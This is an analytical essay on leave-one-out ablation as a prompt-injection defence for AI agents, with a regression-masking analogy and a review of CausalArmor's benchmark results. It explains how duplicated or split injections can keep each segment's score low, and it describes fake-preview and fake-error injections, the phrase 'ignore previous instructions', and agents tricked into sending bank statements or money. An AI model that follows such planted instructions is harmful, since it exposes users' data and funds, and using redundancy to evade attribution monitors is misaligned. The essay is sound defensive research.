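# Leave-one-out ablation and prompt injections spread across several inputs

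## What removing one segment measures, and how an injection can be spread

Leave-one-out ablation traces a language model's output back to parts of its input. It removes one part, keeps the rest, and measures how much less likely the same output becomes. Researchers have used it to find the words or passages behind an answer. Some defences for AI agents now use it to catch attacks. If a proposed action becomes much less likely when a particular web page or email is removed, that page or email probably caused the action. But removing an influential part can make no difference if another part has the same effect on the output. An attacker who can write in several places can create this redundancy on purpose.

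An agent here is a language model that can plan, call tools (a search engine, an inbox, a payment system) and act on the results. Its context is all the text it reads before choosing its next action. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides that text into the user's request, trusted material from whoever runs the system (standing instructions, policies, tool descriptions), and untrusted material from outside, such as retrieved documents and tool results. A segment is one separately removable piece of the context, such as a tool result, a retrieved passage or a single sentence. Many ordinary inputs contain segments from different sources. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) gives the examples of product reviews to be summarized, news articles about one event and descriptions of competing tools, and notes that an attacker may control only some of the segments.

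An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in outside content that an agent reads while doing a user's task. The attacker is whoever owns or supplies that content, as Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic AI Security*, whereas in a direct injection the attacker is the person typing the prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to search the inbox for the date of a dental appointment and add it to the calendar. The agent opens a dozen messages, and one from a stranger contains a sentence asking for the latest bank statement to be sent to an outside address. The injection has worked if the agent then proposes to send the statement.

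### The score for one segment and for several

The test starts after the agent has read the full context *C* and proposed an action *a*, in this case the call that sends the statement. The defender does not ask the agent to decide again. A model computes the probability of that same action with the full context, and then with one segment *s* missing. The leave-one-out influence of the segment is the difference in log-probability:

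$$\Delta_s = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus \{s\})$$

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) gives this formula for a model's answers to questions, and Kim and colleagues apply it to tool calls. With natural logarithms, an influence of 1 means that removing the segment makes the action about 2.7 times less likely, and an influence of 6.8 means about 900 times less likely. Scoring all *m* segments takes *m* + 1 passes through the model, one for the full context and one for each deletion.

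Nothing restricts the deletion to one segment. For a set *A*, the joint influence is

$$\Delta_A = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus A)$$

Liu and colleagues call this leave-*k*-out when the set has *k* members. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the same quantity to compare attribution methods. They delete the *k* segments that a method ranks highest and measure how far the log-probability of the response drops.

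A polite request and a string of gibberish get the same leave-one-out score if they have the same effect on the action. This is a good part of the method's appeal, since filters that look for suspicious phrasing tend to fail on new phrasing. But the score always depends on the rest of the context, because it measures the difference a segment makes when every other segment stays.

Estimating leave-one-out values with fewer model evaluations does not change this. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that an algorithm can estimate all the leave-one-out values to within an error ε using a number of model evaluations that grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, regardless of prompt length. The guarantee holds if the model's response to partly suppressed input is smooth enough, a condition they call stability. But the algorithm still estimates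 leave-one-out values, so if a malicious segment's true value is only 0.02, even a perfect estimate will be that low.

### Four arrangements

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Each row gives the probability of the harmful action with all the injected segments present, with one removed, and with all removed.

| Arrangement | All present | One removed | None left | Influence of each segment | Joint influence |
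|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single injection | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Duplicated injection: two copies, either sufficient | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| Split injection: two parts, both necessary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Thinly spread influence: six segments | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Leave-one-out suits a single injection best, because the score of the segment containing it measures the injection's whole effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a close relative of leave-one-out, called ContextCite, on contexts with a single injection. ContextCite deletes random subsets of the context and fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each segment a weight. They report that the injection ranked as the most influential segment more than 95% of the time. Their detailed results are more mixed, with 98.8% for one type of attack on the model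 Llama-3-8B but 90% and 85% for two types on the smaller Phi-3-mini.

In a duplicated injection, the same instruction appears in two emails, and either copy is enough. Deleting one lowers the probability only from 0.92 to 0.90. Each copy therefore scores 0.02, about what a harmless message might score, while the pair together scores 6.8. Statisticians call this problem masking and encountered it decades earlier in regression. The joint influence is the sum of 0.02 from removing the first copy and 6.80 from then removing the second. Leave-one-out measures only the first of these steps for each copy.

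The low score does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and therefore

$$\Delta_s \le -\log P(a \mid C \setminus \{s\})$$

If the remaining copy alone brings the action to a probability of 0.90, the copy under test cannot score above 0.11. If the remaining copy brings it only to 0.50, the maximum score is 0.69. Masking is therefore worst for strong injections, while weak ones that need repetition to work can score higher.

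The effect has been measured, though in documents without an attacker. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDF files in which the required fact appears more than once, for instance in a chart and again in a sentence restating it. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the fact, and covered instances of it. When they covered only the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, 76–94% of the answers that were correct with nothing covered stayed correct. When they covered every instance they had found, 20–53% did. For 41–56% of these answers, testing only the listed location would make it seem unnecessary, although the answer fails once all the instances are covered. Covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers, at most about 10%.

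The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model. Yuan and colleagues built the inputs to always include a copy, so the figures indicate how large the effect is when copies exist. The questions also tested facts, and an agent may treat a repeated instruction differently from a repeated number. Still, the results follow the pattern in the table.

In a split injection, half of the instruction is in one email and half in another, and the agent needs both to act. Removing either half lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.01, so each scores 4.5. The two scores add up to 9.0, more than the joint influence of 6.8, because each deletion alone removes most of the effect and the sum counts that loss twice. This overcounting does not harm detection. Spreading an instruction over several segments does not by itself defeat the test, and in this arrangement it produces two alarms where a single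 injection would produce one.

Thinly spread influence is harder to classify. If six segments each add 1 to the log-probability of the action, perhaps by making it look a little more routine, their joint influence is a substantial 6, though no single segment is decisive. A score of 1 still matters, because removing one segment lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.33, and the agent may well then choose something else. Whether the test flags a segment depends on the threshold and on what harmless segments usually score. If sixty segments added 0.1 each, their scores would be indistinguishable from noise. Kim and colleagues concede that an ideal attacker could spread influence so thinly that no segment crosses their threshold. They doubt that anyone can easily do this in natural language, where instructions tend to concentrate their effect in one place. This is plausible for thin spreading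 but doesn't apply to duplication, in which every copy is a complete and concentrated instruction.

These cases differ in the joint influence of a set minus the sum of its members' individual influences. This difference is +6.8 for the two copies, −2.2 for the two parts, and 0 for the six thin segments. When it is near zero, as it often is in ordinary question answering, individual scores summarize the set's influence fairly. Liu and colleagues compared the influence of whole paragraphs with the summed influence of their sentences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, and found a correlation of 0.97. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example with 98 sentences in which two carry the answer and removing both has about the same effect as the two separate removals added together. Neither result is strong evidence that individual scores are reliable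 against an attacker. HotpotQA contexts include many distractor paragraphs that have almost no influence by either measure, and these can keep the correlation high even if the sum is badly wrong for a few paragraphs with repeated content. More importantly, an attacker chooses what the injected segments contain and has good reason to choose text whose joint influence differs from the sum.

### How many segments have to go

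Copies and parts are the two ends of one scale. Suppose *n* segments carry an injection and any *k* of them are enough to cause the action. After someone deletes *r* of them, *n* − *r* remain, and the action survives as long as *n* − *r* is at least *k*. It first fails at

$$r = n - k + 1$$

This is the minimum removal size, the smallest number of segments that a defender must remove together to change the action. It is 5 when any one of five segments is sufficient, 3 when any three of the five are sufficient, and 1 when all five are necessary. Deleting a single segment changes the action only when *k* = *n*, so for any smaller *k* the test measures almost no effect for every segment. Deleting two at a time changes the action only when *k* is at least *n* − 1.

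The same arithmetic appears in philosophical work on an old problem about causation. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the win. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* counts a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it under some other circumstances. It grades the vote's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes that would make the vote critical. At 11–0, five other votes must change first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds the contrasting case of a 6–5 win, where every winning vote is critical and has responsibility 1. Since six votes win, the first case has *n* = 11 and *k* = 6, the second has *n* = *k* = 6, and in both the degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the minimum removal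 size. Halpern calls the measure naive and suggests that responsibility might sometimes fall off exponentially with *N* instead. Under either version, a voter in a landslide gets a positive score, whereas plain leave-one-out gives that voter zero.

The *n* − *k* + 1 rule assumes that the injected segments are interchangeable, but the parts of a split injection may not be. Suppose an injection needs two parts, A and B, and each is placed in two segments, making four in total. Deleting any one segment leaves a complete set, so removing one segment no longer reveals the injection. The minimum removal size is 2, but only two of the six possible pairs stop the action when removed: both copies of A, or both copies of B. Removing any other pair leaves one A and one B in place. In general, the minimum removal size is the number of copies of the least repeated part, so one deletion is enough only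 if some part occurs just once. This example is hypothetical, but *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions split across separate tool outputs can still succeed.

### The size of a segment

All of these counts depend on where the defender draws the boundaries between segments. For example, an email might contain the malicious sentence twice, once near the top and once in the signature. If the whole tool result is one segment, both copies are removed together, and they count as a single injection with a score of 6.8. If each sentence is a segment, they count as a duplicated injection and each scores 0.02, even though the text, the agent and the action are the same.

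Published methods differ in how they divide the context into segments. In Kim and colleagues' implementation, each untrusted segment is one tool result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but note that documents, paragraphs or words would also work. When they tried single words, their scores predicted the effect of random deletions less well. One explanation they offer is that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. That fits the arithmetic above, since smaller segments turn more of the context's internal structure into interactions between segments, which scoring one segment at a time leaves out.

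Large segments also have drawbacks. A tool result usually contains things the agent legitimately needs. If the user says "pay the attached invoice", the invoice supplies the account number and the amount, so removing it makes the correct payment much less likely. In that case, high influence is a sign that the agent is doing its job, which is why Kim and colleagues compare each untrusted segment with the user's request instead of flagging high influence alone. Large segments also make it harder to locate an injection, and they combine its copies only when those copies fall inside the same segment. Two reviews posted under different names, or two emails sent an hour apart, remain separate segments under any scheme that divides the input by tool result or by source.

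### Alarm, location and repair

A defence built on these scores has to flag when outside content is driving an action, locate the segments responsible, and make the action safe, usually by deleting or rewriting those segments and letting the agent choose again. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these jobs for evidence about another.

A test can detect an injection without locating it. Deleting both copies of a duplicated injection together produces a drop of 6.8, which shows that something in the pair is driving the action but not whether one of the two emails is harmless. Success at locating injections also doesn't show that a method's alarms are reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on one family of optimised attacks, counting only the 91 of 100 attempts that had succeeded, and it ranked the injection first in 90 of them. Because every one of those contexts contained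 a working injection, the result is good evidence about location but doesn't measure how often the same scores would flag a clean context.

Leave-one-out can also locate only part of an injection. If part A of a split injection occurs once and part B twice, leave-one-out gives A a high score and both copies of B scores near zero. It correctly detects the injection and flags A, but it treats both copies of B as harmless. It can also make the opposite error, which statisticians call swamping, and flag a harmless segment because harmful ones are present.

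With exact copies, even the right location is unclear. Yuan and colleagues note that if two regions state the same fact, masking either or both cannot reveal which one the model used. Methods that average over many deletions also have trouble with copies. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, the listed passage received about a third of the score it would have had without a copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, because the copies shared the credit. Shapley values, which average a segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be added, also divide credit among copies. For a defender, finding all the copies matters more than knowing which one the model used. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate that search by having a model check candidate passages for the same fact. Even after they credited it with genuine copies that their own annotation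 had missed, their detector found only 55% of the pages with a copy, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one.

How many injected segments a defender must find to stop the harmful action depends on how the injection is spread. Removing any one part of a split injection stops the action, at least until a later message supplies the missing part. A duplicated injection stops working only when every copy is gone, so finding and cleaning one of two copies leaves the probability of the harmful action at 0.90. Attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected goal, is the usual measure of whether a defence stops the action, but it is little evidence of whether the defence detected the injection or located its segments. A system that rewrites every tool result, suspicious or not, can bring the rate close to zero without raising an alarm or finding a segment.

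## Regression outliers that hide one another

In regression, masking comes up when someone fits a line to data and then checks which points the line depends on. This setting is much simpler than an agent's because a short formula gives the effect of deleting a point, and the formula shows why the leave-one-out test fails.

### Deleting one point from a fitted line

Take some points (*x*, *y*) and a line that must pass through the origin, *y* = *bx*. The residual of point *i* is the vertical gap between the point and the line, *e*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *bx*ᵢ. Least squares chooses the slope that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, which gives

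$$b = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

Because the gaps are squared, a single distant point can outweigh many ordinary ones. One gap of 10 adds 100 to the sum, while ten gaps of 1 add 10 in total.

How much a point can pull the line depends on its leverage, which in this model is

$$h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum x_j^2}$$

If *y*ᵢ rises by 1, the line's height at *x*ᵢ rises by the leverage *h*ᵢ. Leverage depends only on where the point sits along the *x* axis, so a point can have high leverage and still lie exactly on the line that the other points follow. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients in the model (Carnegie Mellon University, *Lecture 20*, 2015), which is 1 here. Because the total is fixed, two identical points must share the leverage that one of them would have had alone, and much of masking follows from this sharing.

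Deleting point *i* takes *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ out of the top of the fraction for *b* and *x*ᵢ² out of the bottom. Writing *y*ᵢ as *bx*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ and simplifying gives the one-case deletion formula:

$$b_{(-i)} = b - \frac{x_i e_i}{(1-h_i)\sum x_j^2}$$

Every term on the right comes from the fit to the full data, so the line doesn't need refitting. A high-leverage point pulls the line towards itself, which makes its own residual small, and the factor 1 − *h*ᵢ corrects for this. Dividing *e*ᵢ by 1 − *h*ᵢ gives the gap between the point and the line fitted to the other points.

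Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned this change into a single score. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when one point is deleted, and scales the total by the number of coefficients *p* and the estimated error variance *s*² (the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − *p*). It simplifies to

$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2\,h_i}{p\,s^2\,(1-h_i)^2}$$

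A point can therefore be influential because it lies far from the line, because it has high leverage, or because of a combination of the two. In one of Cook's examples, which uses economic data from 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest residual (after scaling for leverage) is 1956, but deleting 1951 changes the fit much more. Cook's distance is 0.23 for 1956 and 0.61 for 1951.

Cook compared the score with confidence regions, the ranges of coefficient values that the data leave plausible at a given level. Cook thought there might be reason for concern if deleting one point moved the estimate to the edge of the 50% region. In an uncomplicated analysis, deleting any one point should leave the estimate well within the 10% region. Later analysts have often used a fixed cut-off instead. Steiger reports in *Outliers, Leverage, and Influence* that many authors use 1 and others use 4/(*n* − *k*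 − 1), where *k* is the number of predictors, but warns against relying on simple cut-offs. The second rule is commonly simplified to 4/*n*.

### Ten good points and a few bad ones

Suppose ten good points lie at (1, 0) and *m* bad points lie at (10, 10). The good points alone give a slope of 0, and the bad points alone give a slope of 1.

| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with all points | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
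| Slope after deleting one bad point | 0 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| Slope after deleting all bad points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leverage of each bad point | 0.909 | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Residual of each bad point | 0.909 | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Residual of each good point | −0.909 | −0.952 | −0.968 |
| Cook's distance of each bad point | 100 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cut-off 4/*n* | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

With one bad point the method works perfectly. Deleting that point returns the slope to 0, and its Cook's distance of 100 is far above any cut-off. Adding a second bad point at the same place makes the fit slightly worse, yet the score of each bad point falls to 0.45. The deletion formula gives the reason. The sum of *x*² is 10 + 200 = 210, so deleting one bad point lowers the slope by

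$$\frac{10 \times 0.476}{210 \times 0.524} = 0.043$$

and leaves it at 0.909, exactly where a single bad point would have put it. Deleting the second one then lowers it by the remaining 0.909. The duplicated injection in the previous section had the same pattern, with a step of 0.02 for the first copy and 6.80 for the second.

Whether the pair escapes depends on the cut-off. A score of 0.45 is below 1 but above 4/12 = 0.33, so the looser rule misses both bad points and the stricter one catches them. With three bad points the score is 0.09, and both rules miss all three. Cook's own yardstick lasts longer. Deleting one of two bad points moves the slope almost to the edge of the 50% region, and deleting one of three still moves it to the edge of the 23% region, which is more than Cook wanted to see. It takes about five bad points to bring the figure down to 10%. For any number of them, the score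 works out as

$$D = \frac{10\,(9+m)}{m\,(10m-9)^2}$$

which falls roughly as 1/*m*³ while the bad points are few, and slows towards 1/*m*² once they make up a large part of the data. So a stricter cut-off buys some protection, but a few more copies use it up.

The order of the scores holds up better than their size. With three bad points, each good point has a Cook's distance of about 0.004, so the bad ones still rank first by a wide margin. They rank first until there are eleven of them, when they outnumber the good points. Someone who knew that the data contained bad points could find them here by checking the top of the list, but a rule that flags only high scores would miss them. The ranking holds up partly by luck, because every good point happens to sit close to the origin and has almost no leverage.

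Residuals alone give a worse answer. With two bad points, each bad point has a residual of 0.476 and each good one has a residual of −0.952, twice as large in absolute value. Picking the points furthest from the line would therefore select the ten good ones, an effect called swamping. The usual correction divides each residual by its own expected spread, but the good points still rank as more extreme, at −1.03 compared with 0.71 for the bad ones. The correction does work with a single bad point, where the raw residuals are equal in size but the corrected ones are 3.16 for the bad point and −0.96 for the good ones. At *m* = 2, none of the corrected values is large enough to flag a point as an outlier, so in this example swamping reverses the ranking without causing any good point to be flagged.

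In a demonstration by Steiger, a legitimate point near the edge of a cloud of 20 has a scaled residual of −2.53 when one outlier is present, even though the legitimate point lies near the line fitted without that outlier. As more outliers join the first, the legitimate point looks more and more like an outlier, while the original outlier looks more and more normal.

### Where the two words came from

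Both terms were in use for simpler problems than regression. *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations* (Fieller, 1976) discusses them for plain lists of measurements, where the question is whether the most extreme values belong with the rest. One natural procedure tests the most extreme value, removes it if it fails, and repeats until a value passes. Fieller describes masking as a fault of this procedure. Several outliers inflate the estimated spread so much that even the most extreme one passes, and the search stops before removing anything.

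A small invented example shows the effect. Nine values of 0 and one of 10 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so the 10 lies 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, well beyond the usual 5% cut-off of about 2.2 for ten values. With eight values of 0 and two of 10, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4.22. Each 10 is then only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, so neither is flagged as an outlier.

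Fieller's swamping is the corresponding fault of testing several values together. If one value is extreme enough, a test of the two most extreme values can flag both as outliers, even though the second is ordinary. The foreword to the thesis lists identifying swamping among its contributions. Masking was clearly noticed earlier, since Fieller refers to cases that Pearson and Chandra Sekar discussed in 1936, but it is harder to say who first used the word. Later writers on regression broadened swamping to cover any good observation that looks bad because of bad ones elsewhere, including when observations are tested one at a time, and that is the sense used here.

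Fieller's original usage is still a useful warning to anyone hoping to fix masking by removing several items at once, because group tests have their own characteristic error. Masking is also still a problem today. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for small sets of observations whose removal would overturn a study's conclusion, and finds cases where one outlier hides the effect of another and makes the search fail.

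### Ten bad points that incriminate four good ones

The twelve-point example has one predictor and exact copies. In 1984 Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published a larger artificial data set that has become a standard test for outlier methods. It has 75 observations, each with three predictors and one response. In 61 of them, the predictors are small and the response is close to 0. Ten are bad leverage points, with predictors near 10, 20 and 30 and responses near 10. The other four are good leverage points, meaning that they have extreme predictors but still follow the pattern of the majority. Their predictors lie even further out, at roughly 11 to 12, 23 to 34 and 34 to 37, but their responses are close to 0.

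Least squares, fitted to all 75 observations, generally fits the ten bad points among these fourteen better than the four good ones. It misses the bad points by between 2.6 and 4.5 units and the good points by between 3.8 and 9.4. Cook's distance is above 1 for only one observation, a good leverage point with a score of about 2.1. The ten bad points score between 0.03 and 0.08. The stricter cut-off of 4/75, or 0.053, flags all four good points and at most two of the bad ones.

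Leverage also fails to identify the bad points. The model has four coefficients, so the average leverage is 4/75, and a common rule flags any point above twice that average, or about 0.107. The bad points have leverages of about 0.06 to 0.09, so the rule misses all of them, but it flags three of the four good points.

The twelve-point example already shows most of the explanation. The ten bad points sit close together and share their leverage, so deleting one leaves nine others to hold the surface in nearly the same place. The larger data set adds four good points in the same remote region. The bad cluster lifts the surface there to a height of around 6 or 7, far above the good points' responses near 0. Deleting a good point then changes the fit noticeably, because only three others remain to pull the surface back down.

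If an analyst acted on these diagnostics and deleted the four good leverage points, nothing in that region would counterbalance the bad ones, and the surface would fit them even more closely. Deleting the right observations requires treating the ten bad points as a group, or starting from a fit that they cannot control. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, removing one member of a cluster may change the model very little while removing them all may change it a great deal, and the number of possible groups soon becomes too large to check, so the analyst has to think instead of trying them all.

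### What a deletion score assumes about the points that stay

Jensen and Ramirez (2014), in *Noncentralities Induced in Regression Diagnostics*, argue that the problem lies in the standard tests themselves, not just in a few awkward data sets. These tests delete one or more observations, fit the model to the rest, and check whether the deleted ones lie further from that fit than chance would allow. The tables of critical values are calculated on the assumption that only the deleted observations can be bad. If any remaining observations are also bad, the test statistic no longer has the distribution used for the tables.

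Jensen and Ramirez split the error in the remaining observations into two parts. The model can fit one part by changing its coefficients. This shift may leave good deleted observations far from the fit, which raises the statistic and causes swamping. No choice of coefficients can fit the other part, so it adds scatter. Any gap between the deleted observations and the fit is then less surprising, which lowers the statistic. In a special case, the deleted observations are bad in exactly the way that a fit to the remaining bad ones predicts. The gap then disappears, and the test cannot detect a problem in either group.

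The twelve-point example comes close to that special case. With a single bad point, deleting it leaves ten points that predict a value of 0 at *x* = 10 with no scatter, and the deleted point is 10 units from that prediction. With two bad points, deleting one leaves eleven points that predict 9.09, so the deleted point is only 0.91 away, and the scatter of the remaining points rises from 0 to 0.95. The remaining bad point pulls the prediction towards the deleted one and widens the margin of error.

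In a numerical example, Jensen and Ramirez take seven points on a curve, shift points 1 and 2 by two standard deviations of the noise, and calculate how often a 5% test flags each pair. The test flags the shifted pair 7.2% of the time and points 3 and 4, neither of which was shifted, 6.9% of the time. It is least likely to flag pairs that combine the shifted point 1 with one of points 4 to 7, at 3.2–3.6%, which is below the rate for clean data.

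This example is less damning than it first looks, because with seven points and three coefficients the test has very little power. Its 7.2% is hardly better than the 5% it would reach by chance, so the outlying pair was unlikely to stand out. But Jensen and Ramirez also find a direction in which to shift points 1 and 2 so that the sound pair, points 3 and 4, is almost exactly as likely to be flagged as the outlying pair, however large the shift.

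They conclude that deletion diagnostics can no longer be recommended for their usual purposes. That seems too strong for data with one suspect observation, where the diagnostics do what Cook designed them to do, but they are right about how the results are interpreted. Deletion always correctly calculates the effect of removing a point, and without this point the slope really would be 0.909. But it is a mistake to infer from a small change that the point is sound, or from a large change that it is bad, when the remaining points may themselves be bad. Leave-one-out scores for an agent's context also rely on the assumption that the remaining inputs are sound.

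### Where a line stops resembling an agent

Moving the regression slope from 0.952 to 0.909 makes every prediction from the line slightly better. But lowering the probability of a bank transfer from 0.92 to 0.90 usually doesn't change what an agent does, since it either makes the transfer or doesn't. Although the log-probability changes smoothly, as the slope does, a defender cares about the agent's action, which can stay the same through several deletions and then switch at the next.

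The deletion formula also has no counterpart for an agent's response to text. In regression, the full fit is enough to calculate the effect of removing any point, and in the twelve-point example a line of algebra gives the score for any number of copies. For a language model, we have to run the model on the shortened context. A second copy of an instruction might make the model more likely to follow it or more likely to treat it as suspicious. The order and wording of the copies could matter too, whereas the order of the rows doesn't affect a least-squares fit. Regression therefore helps explain how redundancy hides influence, but it can't predict how strongly two emails will mask each other. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues on repeated facts are better evidence for that.

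When an injection splits an instruction across inputs, one half may have no effect without the other. No choice of bad points in the regression example would reproduce this, because the slope is a weighted average of the slopes implied by the individual points, so each bad point affects it separately.

The harmless material also differs. The ten points at (1, 0) are evidence against a slope of 1, which is why the bad points count as bad. A dozen ordinary emails about appointments and deliveries do not contradict a request to send a bank statement, because they are about something else. A defender can hope for the honest majority to expose the injected segments only when the task has honest segments that address the same question.

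## CausalArmor: a leave-one-out test on an agent's tool calls

CausalArmor (Kim and colleagues, February 2026) scores an agent's proposed tool calls by leave-one-out ablation and uses the scores to decide which outside content to clean. Many defences rewrite or check every tool result, although most contain no attack. This slows the agent down and sometimes removes information the user needs. CausalArmor mainly aims to avoid both problems by cleaning outside text only when it seems to be causing an action that could do harm.

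They expected the user's request to be the main influence on such an action in ordinary work. In a successful attack, the request should have almost no influence and some piece of outside text should have a great deal. CausalArmor therefore compares the influence of each outside segment with the influence of the request.

### From a proposed action to a second attempt

The check runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, which is any call that writes, sends or executes something, or that the operator has listed. Searching and reading go unchecked, so in the earlier dental appointment example, the agent can open all twelve emails without triggering the check. It first runs when the agent proposes to add a calendar entry or send the bank statement.

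CausalArmor then builds a batch of contexts: the full context, one without the user's request, and one without each untrusted segment in turn. If the agent opened the twelve emails with twelve separate calls, each result is one segment and the batch contains fourteen contexts. A smaller proxy model computes the log-probability of the agent's output in each context. Kim and colleagues mostly used Gemma-3-12B-IT, because companies that sell access to the strongest models usually don't provide the log-probabilities the test needs. They judged each proxy by how well the whole defence worked with it. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion identified nearly all.

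The scored output includes the agent's reasoning as well as the tool call, so its length varies. CausalArmor divides each influence by the number of tokens in the output, |*a*|:

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\Delta_X}{|a|}$$

It flags a segment *s* when

$$\bar\Delta_s > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where *U* is the user's request and τ is a margin. At the default of τ = 0, a segment must have more influence than the request. A larger margin flags more segments, and a very large one flags them all. Because the same length divides both sides, normalisation makes no difference at the default setting. It matters only when τ is not zero, since it lets one margin serve for both short and long outputs.

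CausalArmor gives another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, each flagged segment along with the user's request, and instructs it to rewrite the segment without instructions or hidden text while keeping the facts relevant to the request. CausalArmor then replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged segment with a notice that the reasoning has been redacted. The agent chooses an action again from the cleaned context, and the published algorithm executes that action without testing it.

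Kim and colleagues illustrate the need for redaction with a banking task. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The file contains an injected claim that the text is only a preview and that the agent must make a payment to see the rest. The agent accepts this in its reasoning and looks up a detail needed for the payment. If the defence cleans the file but not the reasoning, the agent can read that reasoning and propose the payment again. Averaged over models and attacks, the attack success rate was 1.75% without redaction and 0.29% with it.

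### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated environment with 97 user tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking. It pairs these tasks with attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger, and code checks the environment's final state to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal or both. The standard attack is a message written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to do something else first. It succeeded in 57.7% of cases on GPT-4o, compared with 5.4% for a plain instruction to ignore previous instructions.

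Kim and colleagues used this attack and two new ones that Gemini-3-Pro wrote in response to failures of the standard attack. One is the fake preview notice, and the other imitates a tool error with a "recommended action". For a harder test, they used *DoomArena* (2025), a framework in which the attacker can control a product catalogue that a shop's customer-service agent consults. They ran 115 retail tasks with five random seeds. A language model played the attacker and could overwrite or delete catalogue entries as it followed the conversation between agent and customer.

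The table gives results without and then with CausalArmor. Ordinary task success is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Latency is relative to the undefended agent in the same condition.

| Agent and test | Attack success | Ordinary task success | Ordinary latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, AgentDojo standard attack | 32.47% → 0.62% | 53.61% → 56.26% | 1.30× |
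| Claude-4-Sonnet, AgentDojo standard attack | 2.32% → 0% | 89.44% → 82.47% | 1.27× |
| Gemini-3-Pro, AgentDojo standard attack | 5.06% → 0.11% | 92.78% → 86.60% | 1.22× |
| Gemini-3-Pro, DoomArena | 88.87% → 3.65% | 73.57% → 70.96% | 1.38× |

On Gemini-2.5-Flash, CausalArmor also raised the share of user tasks completed during an attack from 32.46% to 50.90%, and latency was 1.96 times the undefended level. It remained effective against the new attacks. For example, the fake error message succeeded against Claude-4-Sonnet 18.97% of the time without a defence and 0.46% of the time with CausalArmor.

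These are good results, but Gemini-3-Pro completed only 84 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with CausalArmor, down from 90 without it. CausalArmor's clearest advantage is over defences that clean everything, such as PromptArmor, which checks every tool result for injections. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, PromptArmor had almost the same attack success rate (0.63%), but the agent completed only 41.24% of ordinary tasks and took 2.44 times as long.

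A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 57.69% to 0% by having a language model clean every tool result. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is easy to build a fragile defence that stops any one fixed attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at particular defences.

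The DoomArena attacker is more demanding because it adapts to the conversation. But Kim and colleagues don't describe giving it the influence scores or telling it to evade them. They leave out task success under attack for DoomArena because an attacker can make a task impossible under any defence by deleting information the task requires.

### Whether the tests included spread injections

Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who divides an instruction over several turns or tool results. They argue that a successful attack still has a "causal bottleneck", because the attacker can spread out the preparation but some particular piece of text must turn it into an immediate demand for action. In their view, that piece will have a large influence on the privileged call, so the test will find it.

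The examples in the paper's appendix do not test this. One injection tells the agent to find the most expensive hotel in Paris and then email the user's passport and credit card numbers to an outside address. Another asks for a bank transfer that mentions one of the user's favourite foods, and a third asks the agent to send a phishing link to everyone the user is meeting that day. Each injection is a complete instruction in a single text, although the agent needs several turns to carry it out. The preview notice has the same limitation, because the false explanation and the demand appear together.

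The argument may well be right for a split injection, since leave-one-out gives each necessary part a high score even when there is no single decisive trigger. It doesn't help with a duplicated injection, where the decisive trigger is in two places.

AgentDojo may already contain some duplicated injections, although Kim and colleagues don't discuss this. Its simulated data contain slots for attack text, and a helper function lists every slot that appears in the output of the tools a user task requires. The example attack in the AgentDojo paper writes the same sentence into every slot on that list. The standard attack's template has blanks only for the user's name, the model's name and the attacker's goal, so it would also put the same text in every slot.

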